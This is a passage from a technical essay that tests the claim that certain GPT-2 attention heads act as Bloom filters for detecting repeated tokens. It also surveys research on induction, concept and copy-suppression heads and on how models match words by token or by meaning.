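| L0H5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
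| L0H1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L3H0 and the control heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/150, so each figure probably comes from 150 probes. In that case, L0H1 went from two false matches to six and L0H5 from none to one, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

A classical filter with 64 bits, one for each number in a GPT-2 key, would give false positives for at least 94% of new items after storing 180 items. Only L1H11 shows the predicted rise in false positives. Balogh accepts that the formula doesn't describe L0H1 and L0H5, and calls them high-capacity filters whose mechanism is still unknown.

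### A perfect fit to two points

The formula fits L1H11 with an R² of 1.0, so it accounts for all the variation in the measured rates. The fitted filter has about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions.

The formula was almost certain to fit this well, because it has two adjustable parameters and only two of the measured values, 62.7% and 97.3%, constrain them. From 50 tokens on, the measured rate is 100%, which any curve that levels off at 100% will reproduce. A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve in statistics, also has two parameters, passes through the same two points and reaches 99.99% at 50 tokens. Balogh himself notes that five data points are too few for a strong comparison between formulas.

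The fitted values are also hard to interpret. The fitted k is 0.86, but a Bloom filter must have a whole number of hash functions. If we set k to 1, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−n/m), and with m at 5.07 it gives 62.7% and 98.1%, which differ from the data by only about one probe in 150. We would get the same curve without any filter if each distinct token had an independent chance of about 18% of setting off a false match.

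In the sweep, L1H11's false-match rate came close to that chance only for fairly similar words. At a cosine of 0.4 the rate was 1%, and two random tokens are usually less similar than that. With a 1% chance per token, about 5% of probes would match falsely after five tokens and 39% after fifty, compared with the measured 63% and 100%. The sweep used whole sentences, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

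A five-bit filter would also be useless in ordinary text, because after twenty distinct tokens it would flag nearly every new one as a repeat. Yet L1H11 clearly picked out the repeats in Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens.

### Many weak matches

The rise can have a simpler cause if the test adds up a probe's attention to the whole prefix. In a related analysis, Balogh counts a head as responding if its total attention to the prefix exceeds 0.1. He doesn't say whether the cut-off in the capacity test applies to the total or to a single token.

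Let b be what the current token contributes to the softmax total, and a the average contribution of an unrelated earlier token. Together, n unrelated tokens get

total weight = na / (na + b)

This exceeds 0.1 when n is greater than b / (9a). If b is 34 times a, four tokens are enough, although each gets less than 3% of the attention. The probe then counts as a false match even though the head has matched nothing.

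The ratio b / a will differ between probes, which turns a sudden jump into a gradual rise. Suppose the number of tokens needed to cross the threshold follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 3.8 and a standard deviation of a factor of 2.4. The formula then gives 62.7% at 5 tokens, 97.3% at 20 and 99.9% at 50. It fits the data as well as the filter does, with the same number of parameters and no bits or hash functions.

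That doesn't prove it right. With b at 34 times a, 50 unrelated tokens would get about 60% of the attention. But in the random strings, L1H11 put an average of 90% of its attention on the current token, which left 10% for everything before it. The tests used different words, and tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary are often rare, but the simple sum can't describe both results with the same values of a and b.

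Changing the threshold would help to decide between the two accounts. If weak matches add up, a probe needs 2.25 times as many tokens to cross a threshold of 0.2 as to cross one of 0.1, and the whole curve should shift accordingly. A real filter's capacity wouldn't depend on the threshold used to measure it. Balogh reports trying thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2, but only for the correlations between heads.

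### The control heads and the first token

The controls were meant to show how heads that don't test membership behave. All of them reached a 100% false-match rate with five distinct tokens. Under the total-attention rule, a head avoids a false match only if it puts at least 90% of its attention on the current token or on positions that don't count, so the test mainly separates heads that attend to the current token from heads that attend elsewhere.

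The averages that Yamagiwa and colleagues published can be used as a check. Tokens in the first half of their random strings, like probes, have no earlier copies. One can calculate limits on how much attention each head gives to earlier tokens in that half from its average over the whole string and the attention it gives to copies in the second half.

| Head | Attention to all earlier tokens when nothing repeats | False matches at 100 distinct tokens |
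|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | at most 0.02 | 0.0% |
| L0H1 | at most 0.03 | 3.3% |
| L1H11 | at most 0.17 | 100% |
| L3H0 | at least 0.67 | 100% |

The two heads with low rates are far below the threshold of 0.1, and L3H0 is far above it. Only L1H11 could be near the threshold, so its rate should be the most sensitive to the number and choice of words.

The attention sink alone could explain the control heads' scores. Balogh doesn't say whether attention to the first token counts, but if it does, a head with an ordinary sink will score 100% whatever the prefix contains. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that in layers 3 to 10 of GPT-2, tokens give the first position more than half of their attention on average. L3H0 and the three control heads are all in these layers, while the heads with lower rates are in layers 0 and 1.

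Indirect evidence suggests that he treated the first token differently in different tests. In the related analysis, 19.7% of 600 probes triggered none of the four heads, which include L3H0. For each of those probes, L3H0 must therefore have given the prefix a total attention of no more than 0.1. L3H0 gives little attention to the current token, so most of its attention must have gone to a position that wasn't counted, most likely the first token. If the capacity test had also excluded that position, L3H0 would probably not have scored 100% throughout.

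### The case of L3H0

Wang and colleagues named L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads in 2022. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement, L0H5 had the highest score, and they listed it in place of L0H10. L3H0 later became Balogh's best example of a Bloom filter. In an earlier version of the capacity test, the inputs grew longer as he added distinct tokens, and the false-positive formula fitted L3H0 with an R² of 0.99. The fitted filter had 59 bits, close to the 64 numbers in a key. The formula also did better than four alternatives, including one based on softmax dilution.

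When he fixed the input length at 200 tokens, the curve disappeared, and L3H0 scored 100% even with five distinct tokens. He concluded that the increasing input length had caused the original curve. He now calls L3H0 a prefix-attention head, meaning that it attends to all earlier tokens, whether or not they match the current one.

His follow-up test doesn't fit this explanation well. He kept the number of distinct tokens at 50 and varied the length from 55 to 200. If length had produced the original curve, the rate should have risen with length, but it was 100% throughout. The 55-token input also held just 50 distinct tokens and five probes, with no padding. That seems to be the same arrangement as in the original test at 50 tokens, where the fitted curve gives 69%. Something other than length must have changed between the two tests, perhaps which positions counted.

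Balogh also argues that L3H0 can't be a Bloom filter because even a five-bit filter would have a false-positive rate below 50% after five items. But his formula gives a rate of at least 62% for such a filter, almost exactly the rate he takes as evidence that L1H11 is a Bloom filter.

Other measurements suggest that L3H0 does respond to what a token is. In the sweep, its false matches disappeared as similarity fell, and Balogh grants that it must be somewhat sensitive to token identity. In the triplets, an unrepeated word gave a random earlier token only 0.005 of its attention, whereas a head that spread its attention evenly over a ten-word sentence would give each word around 0.1. L3H0 also attended strongly to copies 100 tokens back. Most likely, Wang and colleagues were right and L3H0 detects repeats, but it sends its surplus attention to the sink, whereas the layer 0 heads leave theirs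 on the current token.

The failure of the filter account for L3H0 also weakens the case that L1H11 works like a Bloom filter. The account failed even though its formula fit L3H0's curve closely and better than four other formulas did, and L1H11's curve has fewer informative points.

### A head keeps every token

A Bloom filter fills up as items are added because it has a fixed number of bits, m, and doesn't keep the items themselves. An attention head keeps a separate key for each token in the text, so a new token adds a key without overwriting earlier ones.

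The comparison with a 64-bit filter counts only one key, which has 64 entries. L0H5 stores a key for every token, so after 180 tokens it has 11,520 numbers to work with. Even a classical filter with only 64 bits per item would have a false-positive rate below one in a trillion. L0H5 uses far more storage than the 64-bit filter, so it doesn't exceed the capacity of a Bloom filter in any meaningful sense.

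A repeat-detecting head could not do as well with a fixed amount of storage. Goswami and colleagues prove that if a distance-sensitive filter never misses a close item, its storage must grow at least in proportion to the number of items to keep the error rate at a given low level. Under broad conditions, such a filter with no errors needs as much space as a full copy of the set, up to a constant factor.

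Some language models do have a fixed-size memory. Linear attention drops the softmax, so the model can add the product of each key and value to a single matrix and then discard the token. Reading the matrix with one token's key returns that token's value plus interference from all the others. As with the plain dot-product weights described earlier, this interference grows with the number of stored items divided by d, the number of entries in a key. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) calculates the average squared error for random keys. For d = 64, the error is 25% of the value's squared length with 17 stored items and 100% with 65.

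The matrix can hold more values if the model only has to pick the right one from those stored instead of reproducing it. In simulations with keys of length d, from 16 to 256, Qiao found that the number of values the matrix could hold grew roughly in proportion to d when the model had to reproduce them faithfully (d^1.08) and almost as d² when it only had to pick the right one (d^1.83). Both results depend on the keys being unrelated on average. When a common method of making all key entries positive gave the keys an average cosine of 0.685, the matrix could not faithfully reproduce more than one value.

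Qiao also compared small trained models. Each was given a cue paired with an outcome in one context, then the cue without the outcome in a second context, then the cue in the first context again. The softmax models, which could still attend to the original tokens, recovered the original response, with an effect of about 39% in one-layer models. Most of the models with a fixed, error-correcting memory did not recover it.

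The blog post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a toy network that more closely matches a Bloom filter. The network has to assign equal probability to every token in a chosen set, using a residual stream of limited width. The standard Bloom filter analysis gives the width it needs, and an error adds one extra token to the set. As in linear attention, all the items share the same space.

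### Why L0H5 makes so few errors

Storing keys separately is enough to explain the low error rate. Suppose each token has a random key of 64 entries, each +1 or −1, and a query equal to its key. The dot product of a token's query with its own key is then 64. With a different token's key, the dot product is a sum of 64 random signs, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 8.

If a dot product of 32 or more counts as a match, an unrelated token matches about once in 26,000 comparisons. With 180 different tokens in the text, 0.7% of new tokens would match at least one of them. The measured rate for L0H5 is also 0.7%, but that is a coincidence, since the threshold of 32 is arbitrary.

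Now suppose the head had to add the 180 keys together and keep only the total, as a fixed memory would. A stored token would still contribute 64, but the other keys would add noise with a typical size of 8 × √180, or 107. At the same threshold, the memory would falsely match 38% of new tokens and miss 38% of stored ones.

The result also holds with softmax, though the numbers change. With random keys at a sharpness β of 8, 180 unrelated tokens together get 9% of the attention, just below the threshold in the capacity test, and the current token gets the rest. At a β of 12, the unrelated tokens get 0.3%. The sweep suggests a β of about 23 for L0H5. Real embeddings are more alike than random keys, but at this sharpness, tokens at an ordinary distance from each other would still get a tiny share of the attention in total. L0H5's rare false matches should therefore come from particular near neighbours,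 such as another form of the same word. Longer texts should produce more false matches only because they contain more candidates.

### What does fill up

A head's weights can store only a limited number of relations between tokens. A relation is a rule of the form "when token i is current, attend to token j". In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many relations the queries and keys of a layer can hold. The resource needed to store them is the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the number of entries per key.

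In the simplest case, each of m tokens has one target. Adler gives each target a random key of +1s and −1s and gives each token its target's key as a query, so the right pair scores high and all others score near zero. If every token had its own embedding dimension, one head with keys of length proportional to log m would be enough.

Real embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so the vectors overlap and the relations interfere. Splitting the tokens among several heads limits the interference, because each head handles fewer relations. The total key dimension then grows as

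m · log m / d

where d is the number of entries in an embedding. Adler proves that no design can do better than this by more than a constant factor. A version with softmax needs another factor of log m, because the right target also has to outweigh the combined attention of the other tokens.

The simpler version doesn't depend on the length of the text. If the scores separate right from wrong pairs across the whole vocabulary, they also do so in any particular text, which contains only some of the competing tokens. Every item a Bloom filter reads takes up capacity, whereas here training takes up the capacity and reading uses none until softmax makes tokens compete for attention.

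Adler checked the formula by training small attention layers with vocabularies of 64 to 512 tokens and embeddings of 16 to 64 numbers. Accuracy jumped over a narrow range of key dimensions, and the smallest key dimension that worked was about 1.19 times the value given by the formula (R² = 0.94). This fit uses a single slope for twelve combinations of vocabulary and embedding size, so it is far more informative than the fit for L1H11.

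Another experiment used GPT-2's embeddings for 6,144 common tokens in a one-layer transformer. The model had to find a token's partner and then report what the text had paired with it. With a total key dimension of 512, models with several heads were almost perfectly accurate, while models with a single head either reached about 81% accuracy or failed completely. Overlap between GPT-2's embeddings therefore causes errors, at least when the relations are arbitrary.

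Detecting repeats takes far fewer dimensions than storing an arbitrary target for each token. For GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, storing arbitrary targets would take a total key dimension of roughly a thousand if Adler's measured slope holds at that scale, which is more than all twelve heads of a layer have combined. Detecting repeats requires only one rule for the whole vocabulary, "attend to the same token". If a head's query and key matrices are nearly the same, every token matches itself, and 64 dimensions are enough to keep most tokens apart.

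### Combining heads into one answer

A Bloom filter reduces its errors by combining several hash functions, and Balogh asked whether the heads could serve as those functions. He found only weak correlations between their false matches, from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. All four heads responded to every repeated token but to only one of 600 new tokens.

He attributes most of this to the low error rates of L0H1 and L0H5 rather than to combining the heads. The correlations are also weak evidence that the heads are independent. If one head responds falsely to 1% of probes and another to 60%, their correlation can't exceed 0.08, even if the second head responds every time the first one does. All four heads also responded together much more often than independent heads would.

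Even if these heads detect repeats, later layers may not receive a yes-or-no answer. Balogh suggests that the queries and keys perform the test and that the values are secondary, but he hasn't tested this. The values matter because they are all that a head passes on. When L0H5 finds a repeat, it moves about half of its attention from the current "doctor" to the earlier one. In the first layer, the value vectors for the two occurrences differ only in their position part, so the head copies nearly the same information about the word from both. Any signal that the word has occurred before must lie in the difference in position. A later layer could learn to read that signal, but it would also get the earlier word's location, which a Bloom filter can't provide. His ablations don't provide evidence of a dedicated repeat signal either, since replacing the heads' output with its average harmed predictions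 in sentences without repeats at least as much as in sentences with them.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

Like a distance-sensitive filter, these heads check whether a similar token appeared earlier in the text. Over short distances, they also make similar errors, with few misses and with false matches that depend on similarity. But the filter doesn't explain how the heads work. L0H1 and L0H5 behave like a search through a complete list that accepts approximate matches, and a dot product with separately stored keys is enough to explain their low error rates.

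It is less clear whether L1H11 works like a Bloom filter. It responds to more prefixes as they gain distinct tokens, but weak attention summed across tokens, or the choice of which positions to count, could produce the same curve. Plotting its attention to each prefix token separately, excluding the first token and padding, would show whether the extra responses are matches.

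## Matching by token and matching by meaning

In Balogh's sentence triplets, L1H11 also attends to an earlier word such as "doctor" when the current word is a synonym such as "physician". The head may match tokens broadly, responding to any token whose vector is close to the current token's. Or it may match meaning narrowly, responding because the two words mean the same thing, in which case it would not attend to an equally close token with a different meaning.

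### Why one curve can't tell them apart

Average attention falls as the cosine similarity of input embeddings drops, whether a head matches by token or by meaning. A head that matches by meaning shows this pattern because words with the same meaning become rarer at lower cosines. Suppose such a head gives a weight of 0.4 to each word that means the same as the current one and nothing to the rest. If half of the words at a cosine of 0.9 have the same meaning, and a tenth of those at 0.5, its average attention is 0.20 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.5. A head that matches tokens broadly, giving every word at 0.9 a weight of 0.20 and every word at 0.5 a weight of 0.04, would have the same curve.

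Balogh's synonym results don't settle the matter either. In the similarity sweep, 15% of synonyms triggered a false match in L1H11. This is within the range for other words at similar cosines, as expected of a broad token matcher. But some of those other words were also related in meaning (the probe for "chapter" at 0.5 was "trilogy"), and a few unusually close synonyms could account for the whole 15%.

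A better test would keep the embedding similarity fixed and vary how the words are related. All the words in the table would need the same cosine with "doctor", say 0.5.

| Earlier word | Shares with "doctor" | Broad token matcher | Matcher of meaning | Matcher of spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physician | meaning | medium | high | low |
| médecin (French) | meaning | medium | high | low |
| Doctor | meaning and spelling | medium | high | high |
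| doctrine | some spelling | medium | low | high |
| an unrelated token | neither | medium | low | low |

The test needs a word like "doctrine" because spelling variants usually also share a meaning. It would also need many target words, since even a token matcher would not treat every word at 0.5 alike. Translations are hard to test in GPT-2, which learned mainly from English and breaks most foreign words into several tokens.

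### How an induction head finds its match

Much of the evidence on meaning comes from induction heads, which compare the current token with the token before the one they attend to. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed this process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". As in the example with "John" and "went", a head in an earlier layer writes a record of the previous token, "Aunt", into the vector at "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head then compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions, finds the match at "Sally" and copies that token.

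The process takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally" have no information in common at the start.

An induction head compares the current token with a record of the token that came before each earlier token. If the current token is "Aunt" and the earlier text contained "Aunt Sally", the head can attend to "Sally" even though the two words don't resemble each other. A response profile for an induction head should therefore use the similarity between the current token and the token before the one attended to. If the earlier text had contained "Auntie Sally" instead, the record would match only partly, and how much attention "Sally" still got would depend on the head.

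A head can also match on something broader than a single token. Kamath and colleagues used a separately trained network to split the vectors into features, which are directions that are each active on only a small share of texts. In the heads that attended from "Aunt" to "Sally", the score came partly from a general preference for names and partly from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. If the feature's label is right, an uncle's name would also have been a partial match.

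In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the text ends with "Aunt Mary" and the model supplies "Sue". Two comparisons add to the same score. One matches "Mary" with a record that the previous token was "Mary", and the other matches the category of aunts' and uncles' names on both sides. The researchers saw no strong contribution from pairing the token on one side with the category on the other.

A sum of this kind can make one head look like either type of matcher. Suppose a token match adds 3 points to the score and a category match adds 2. An exact repeat matches both ways and scores 5, a word that shares only the category scores 2, and an unrelated word scores 0. If the text contains an exact repeat, the category match gets only e⁻³, or about 5%, of the repeat's weight. If there is no repeat, the category match gets 7.4 times the weight of each unrelated word and may receive the most attention.

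### Token heads and concept heads

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. They found these heads using words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing".

The first prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again followed by "w". The second prompt has different tokens in its first half but is otherwise identical, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. The concept-copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of "ax" after "w", averaged over 1,024 names and other terms. A head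 that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely at that position, so a head that makes "ax" more likely after "w" has probably copied more of the word.

For the token-copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the next random token increased. They also checked whether some heads simply carry lists of tokens. Some heads raised the probability of the second random token, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

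The team gave every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b a concept score and a token score. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other models, and the highest-scoring heads of the two types overlapped little. Concept heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Individual heads had tiny effects. Inserting the output of L14H1, the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b, raised the probability of the right token by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Its score of 0.0011 was still about ten times that of the next concept head.

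Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. The researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which reduces the influence of the attention sink. In Llama-2-7b, token-copying scores correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept-copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word, so attention to these positions accounts for about 40% and 19% of the variation in the respective scores. Some heads do both, such as L11H2, which has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends to the ends of words.

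### Removing one kind of head

The clearest evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the first nine entries of a second list, and had them supply the tenth. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In a nonsense version, both lists contained the same random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary documents and measured how often the models still got the first token of the answer right.

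| Task in Llama-2-7b | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | much worse | largely unaffected |
| Copying nonsense | largely unaffected | fails |
| Copying English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |
| Changing to capitals | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |

Models can still copy English words after either ablation because either kind of head can do it. But a model without its token heads may fail to copy a longer text exactly. After the researchers ablated 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, about 3% of its heads, the model paraphrased a literary sentence that it had just seen twice. It wrote "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single expression with the same effect. The other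 three models also paraphrased the code, but incorrectly.

The separation is less clear in other conditions. When Llama-2-7b translated French words that were single tokens, ablating its concept heads did less damage, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is only one token long. All of Balogh's target words are single tokens, so the clear division seen in longer words may not apply to them. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated, because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had high token-copying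 scores earlier in training.

### Copying a meaning and matching on one

These results show that concept heads copy meanings, but not that they find the right word by its meaning. In the scoring prompts, the word follows an exact repeat of random tokens. In the lists, the same number comes before an item and its translation, so a head can find the tenth word through the repeated "10" and then copy its meaning. The query-key matrix could be matching exact tokens while the value and output matrices pass on a meaning.

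A later experiment has the same limitation. Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian to one for translating a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then often answered with the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The heads' outputs therefore carry a meaning that doesn't depend on the language, but the experiment doesn't show why the heads attended to that word.

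Other heads, called function-vector heads, supply the language. They carry information about the task a prompt calls for. Moving their outputs between some pairs of translation prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these heads with induction heads. According to Feucht and colleagues, it finds that function-vector heads matter more for learning from a few examples. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes "semantic induction heads", which, despite the similar name, are a third kind that encodes relations between words.

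The paraphrases are weak evidence that matching can also be loose. After writing "comments on", Llama-2-7b continued with "his lines". In the original, "his" follows "to", so a strict match on the previous token would not have led to "his". But the model may have used a longer stretch of text to find the right place in the original, or simply predicted a likely phrase.

The weights of concept heads can also show how strongly similarity depends on the features compared. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on vectors from Llama-2-7b. With the raw vectors, the nearest word was the right answer in 47% of cases. This rose to 80% when they first passed the vectors through the combined value and output matrices of 80 concept heads. The matrices of token heads worked better for changes of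 form, such as from "code" to "coding". So "doctor" and "physician" can be close in one part of the vector space and far apart in another, and the cosine of the whole vectors combines both parts in a single number.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pair of routes in a more natural task. The model reads about a technician who goes by "they" and a customer who goes by "she", then has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The routes again differ mainly in what the heads copy. One uses a small number of heads and retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. The other is spread over many heads and repeats the pronoun that appeared last.

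### Heads that match on something other than the token

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of loose matching in Claude 3.5 Haiku using *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads. They found that early induction heads often match literally, while some in the middle layers match words across languages, antonyms, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". These heads are flexible at a different step from concept heads. In the example traced in detail, the head matches loosely but copies exactly what it finds.

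That example is a head processing a poem. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The largest contribution to the attention score comes from pairing a feature for the vowel sound of "gleam" with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. It doesn't match broadly by token, and it doesn't match by meaning either, since rhyming words need not have similar meanings.

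Antonyms are another reason not to call every such match a match on meaning. "Hot" and "cold" have opposite meanings, but both describe temperature and occur in similar contexts. A head that matches them may be responding to the topic, the part of speech or the position in a list. Comparing antonyms with synonyms would narrow this down, and the contrastive method of Lee and colleagues could test each feature separately in the head's query-key matrix.

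Another head in the same model attends more to tokens that are less similar in meaning. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that name five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Before the head's matrices act on them, the vectors of a country and its own cities have an average cosine of 0.17. The average cosine between the resulting queries and keys is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head needs information about which cities belong to which country, but its response profile would fall with similarity instead of rising.

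The attended token itself may explain little about why the same head attends to it. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, this fell to 0.08. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of the "a". Neither number could have been predicted from the similarity between the embeddings of "Ivory" and "a".

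### Exact words at a distance

Matching by meaning seems to fail sooner than matching by token in long texts. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that models could find a passage 95% of the time from a description that shared no words with it, as long as the passage was near the question. In texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they found distant passages this way only 0% to 16% of the time, and a model with 70 billion parameters did no better. The models could still find passages that shared a distinctive word with the question.

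Dilution may be part of the reason. In the idealised head with β = 12, a match with a similarity of 0.5 falls to half the weight when there are 403 unrelated tokens. It takes far more to do the same to an exact repeat. A match on meaning that gets most of the weight in a paragraph can therefore get almost none in a book, even if the head compares words in the same way throughout.

Even heads that depend on a repeated word can attend to some earlier occurrences more than others. In Mistral-7B, the same study found heads in the middle and later layers that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. They copied from the occurrence with the longest run of identical preceding tokens only about half the time, so something else in the context also affects which one they use. The wording still matters, though. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested the induction heads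 that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b on sentences that repeat an item, and found that the heads attended most strongly when the wording around the repeat matched the earlier text.

### Variants of a word in GPT-2

For GPT-2 small, the closest thing to a test with related words is an older study of L10H7, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). It showed that the head mainly attends to words the model is about to repeat and makes them less likely. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 attends to the "love" in the prompt. Its query reflects the word the model predicts, whatever the current word is.

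The study first tested exact matches in the weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted token scored highest with the key for the same token. When the researchers replaced the prediction with the token's own vector after the first MLP, identical tokens matched much less well. The head is therefore more specialised than a general detector of similar vectors.

L10H7 also suppresses variants of the token it attends to. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, but the head suppressed another token even more. In 90% of these cases, the other token was a variant of the attended one. For example, after attending to "prisons", the head mostly suppressed "prison". The attended token and the most suppressed token had an average cosine similarity of 0.52. These results describe what the head does after it attends to a token, so they don't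 by themselves show that its attention matches tokens loosely.

In another experiment, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the part of each query that predicts the exact token in the text. This preserved 25% of the head's effect on the model's output. When they also included the parts that predict variants and adjusted the scores with two learned numbers for every token, they preserved 61%. Variants probably contribute to the match, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them rather than from the adjustments.

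McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour "semantic copy suppression", but their definition covers only differences in capitals, spaces, number, word endings and how the model splits a word into tokens, so "doctor" and "physician" would not count as variants. They also argue that a cosine of 0.52 is too low to fully explain the behaviour, but they report no comparison with unrelated tokens at the same cosine. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the behaviour is a match on word form or a broad response to nearby vectors.

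When the researchers removed the input embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP, GPT-2's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later heads therefore seem to rely on the MLP's version of each token, which is also available to L1H11. A fair test of L1H11 would have to compare "physician" with an unrelated token that is equally similar to "doctor" in both the MLP's version and the input embeddings.

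## What false matches do to a model's output

A false match affects what a model writes only if the head copies something misleading from the wrong token and later layers don't correct it. Researchers have tested parts of this process in several models, but no published experiment seems to follow one false match from a head's score to the model's answer.

### From attention to the next word

If a near match takes a share w of the attention that would otherwise have stayed on the current token, the head's output changes by

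w · (v_near − v_current)

where the v's are the two tokens' value vectors. In Balogh's sentence triplets, L1H11 gives the original word about 0.14 of its attention when the current word is a synonym. If "doctor" and "physician" have similar value vectors, this shift changes the head's output very little.

A false match can do more harm in an induction head, because the head copies from the token after the match. If a text mentions "Auntie Rose" and later contains the word "Aunt", a loose match between "Aunt" and "Auntie" makes "Rose" more likely as the next word. This improves the prediction if both words refer to the same person and worsens it if they don't.

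Even a misleading copy may not change the model's answer. If it adds 2 points to the output score of "Rose", the odds of "Rose" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "Rose" had a probability of 1%, it would then have about 7%, and another word could still be more likely. Later heads can also counteract the copy, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 when the model is about to repeat a word from the text.

Context can weaken a false match before the head copies anything. In the 7-billion-parameter model that *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* examines, a token that follows a single matching token gets 1.7 times the average attention at its distance, and 3.8 times the average if the two preceding tokens both match. The token after a similar word therefore tends to get less attention when that word's neighbours differ from the current word's.

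A head's attention weight is an imperfect guide to its influence. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) tests matching and copying separately with two interventions. One changes the query so that it matches a different earlier association. The other replaces what the head copies while leaving its keys and attention weights fixed. In all eight combinations of model, training run and test position, the same head had the largest effect in both interventions, but it was not always the head with the highest attention weight.

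*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes earlier work in which ablating certain heads weakened the influence of irrelevant text on the output. This supports the later steps of the path, but it doesn't show that false matches start it, because the irrelevant text need not resemble the words it displaces.

### Nouns that partly fit

People make similar errors when they read. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should be "is", but readers slow down less at "are" than when the sentence has "cabinet" instead. Cue-based retrieval, a theory of human memory, explains this as a partial match. The verb "are" prompts a search for a plural subject. "Key" matches only as the subject and "cabinets" only as a plural, so memory sometimes retrieves "cabinets" and the reader overlooks the error.

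Timkey and Linzen (2023) built a language model to test whether attention produces the same effect, in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*. The model is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It has a single attention head, which can attend only to earlier words. They trained 15 copies on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, and ten of the copies also learned to predict each word's grammatical category. They then gave the copies sentences from a human experiment. In these sentences, the verb never fits the subject, "drawer".

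| Verb | What is wrong | Other noun doesn't fit | Other noun fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | number | The drawer with the handle really | The drawer with the handles really |
| cuts | meaning | The drawer with the handle really | The drawer with the knife really |
| cut | both | The drawer with the handle really | The drawer with the knives really |

For each sentence, the researchers measured the verb's attention to its subject as a share of its total attention to the two nouns. This share fell when the other noun fitted the verb. In these sentences, the model also gave the wrong verb a higher probability. When the verb didn't fit its subject in either number or meaning, the effects of the other noun fitting in number and in meaning added up, as they did in people.

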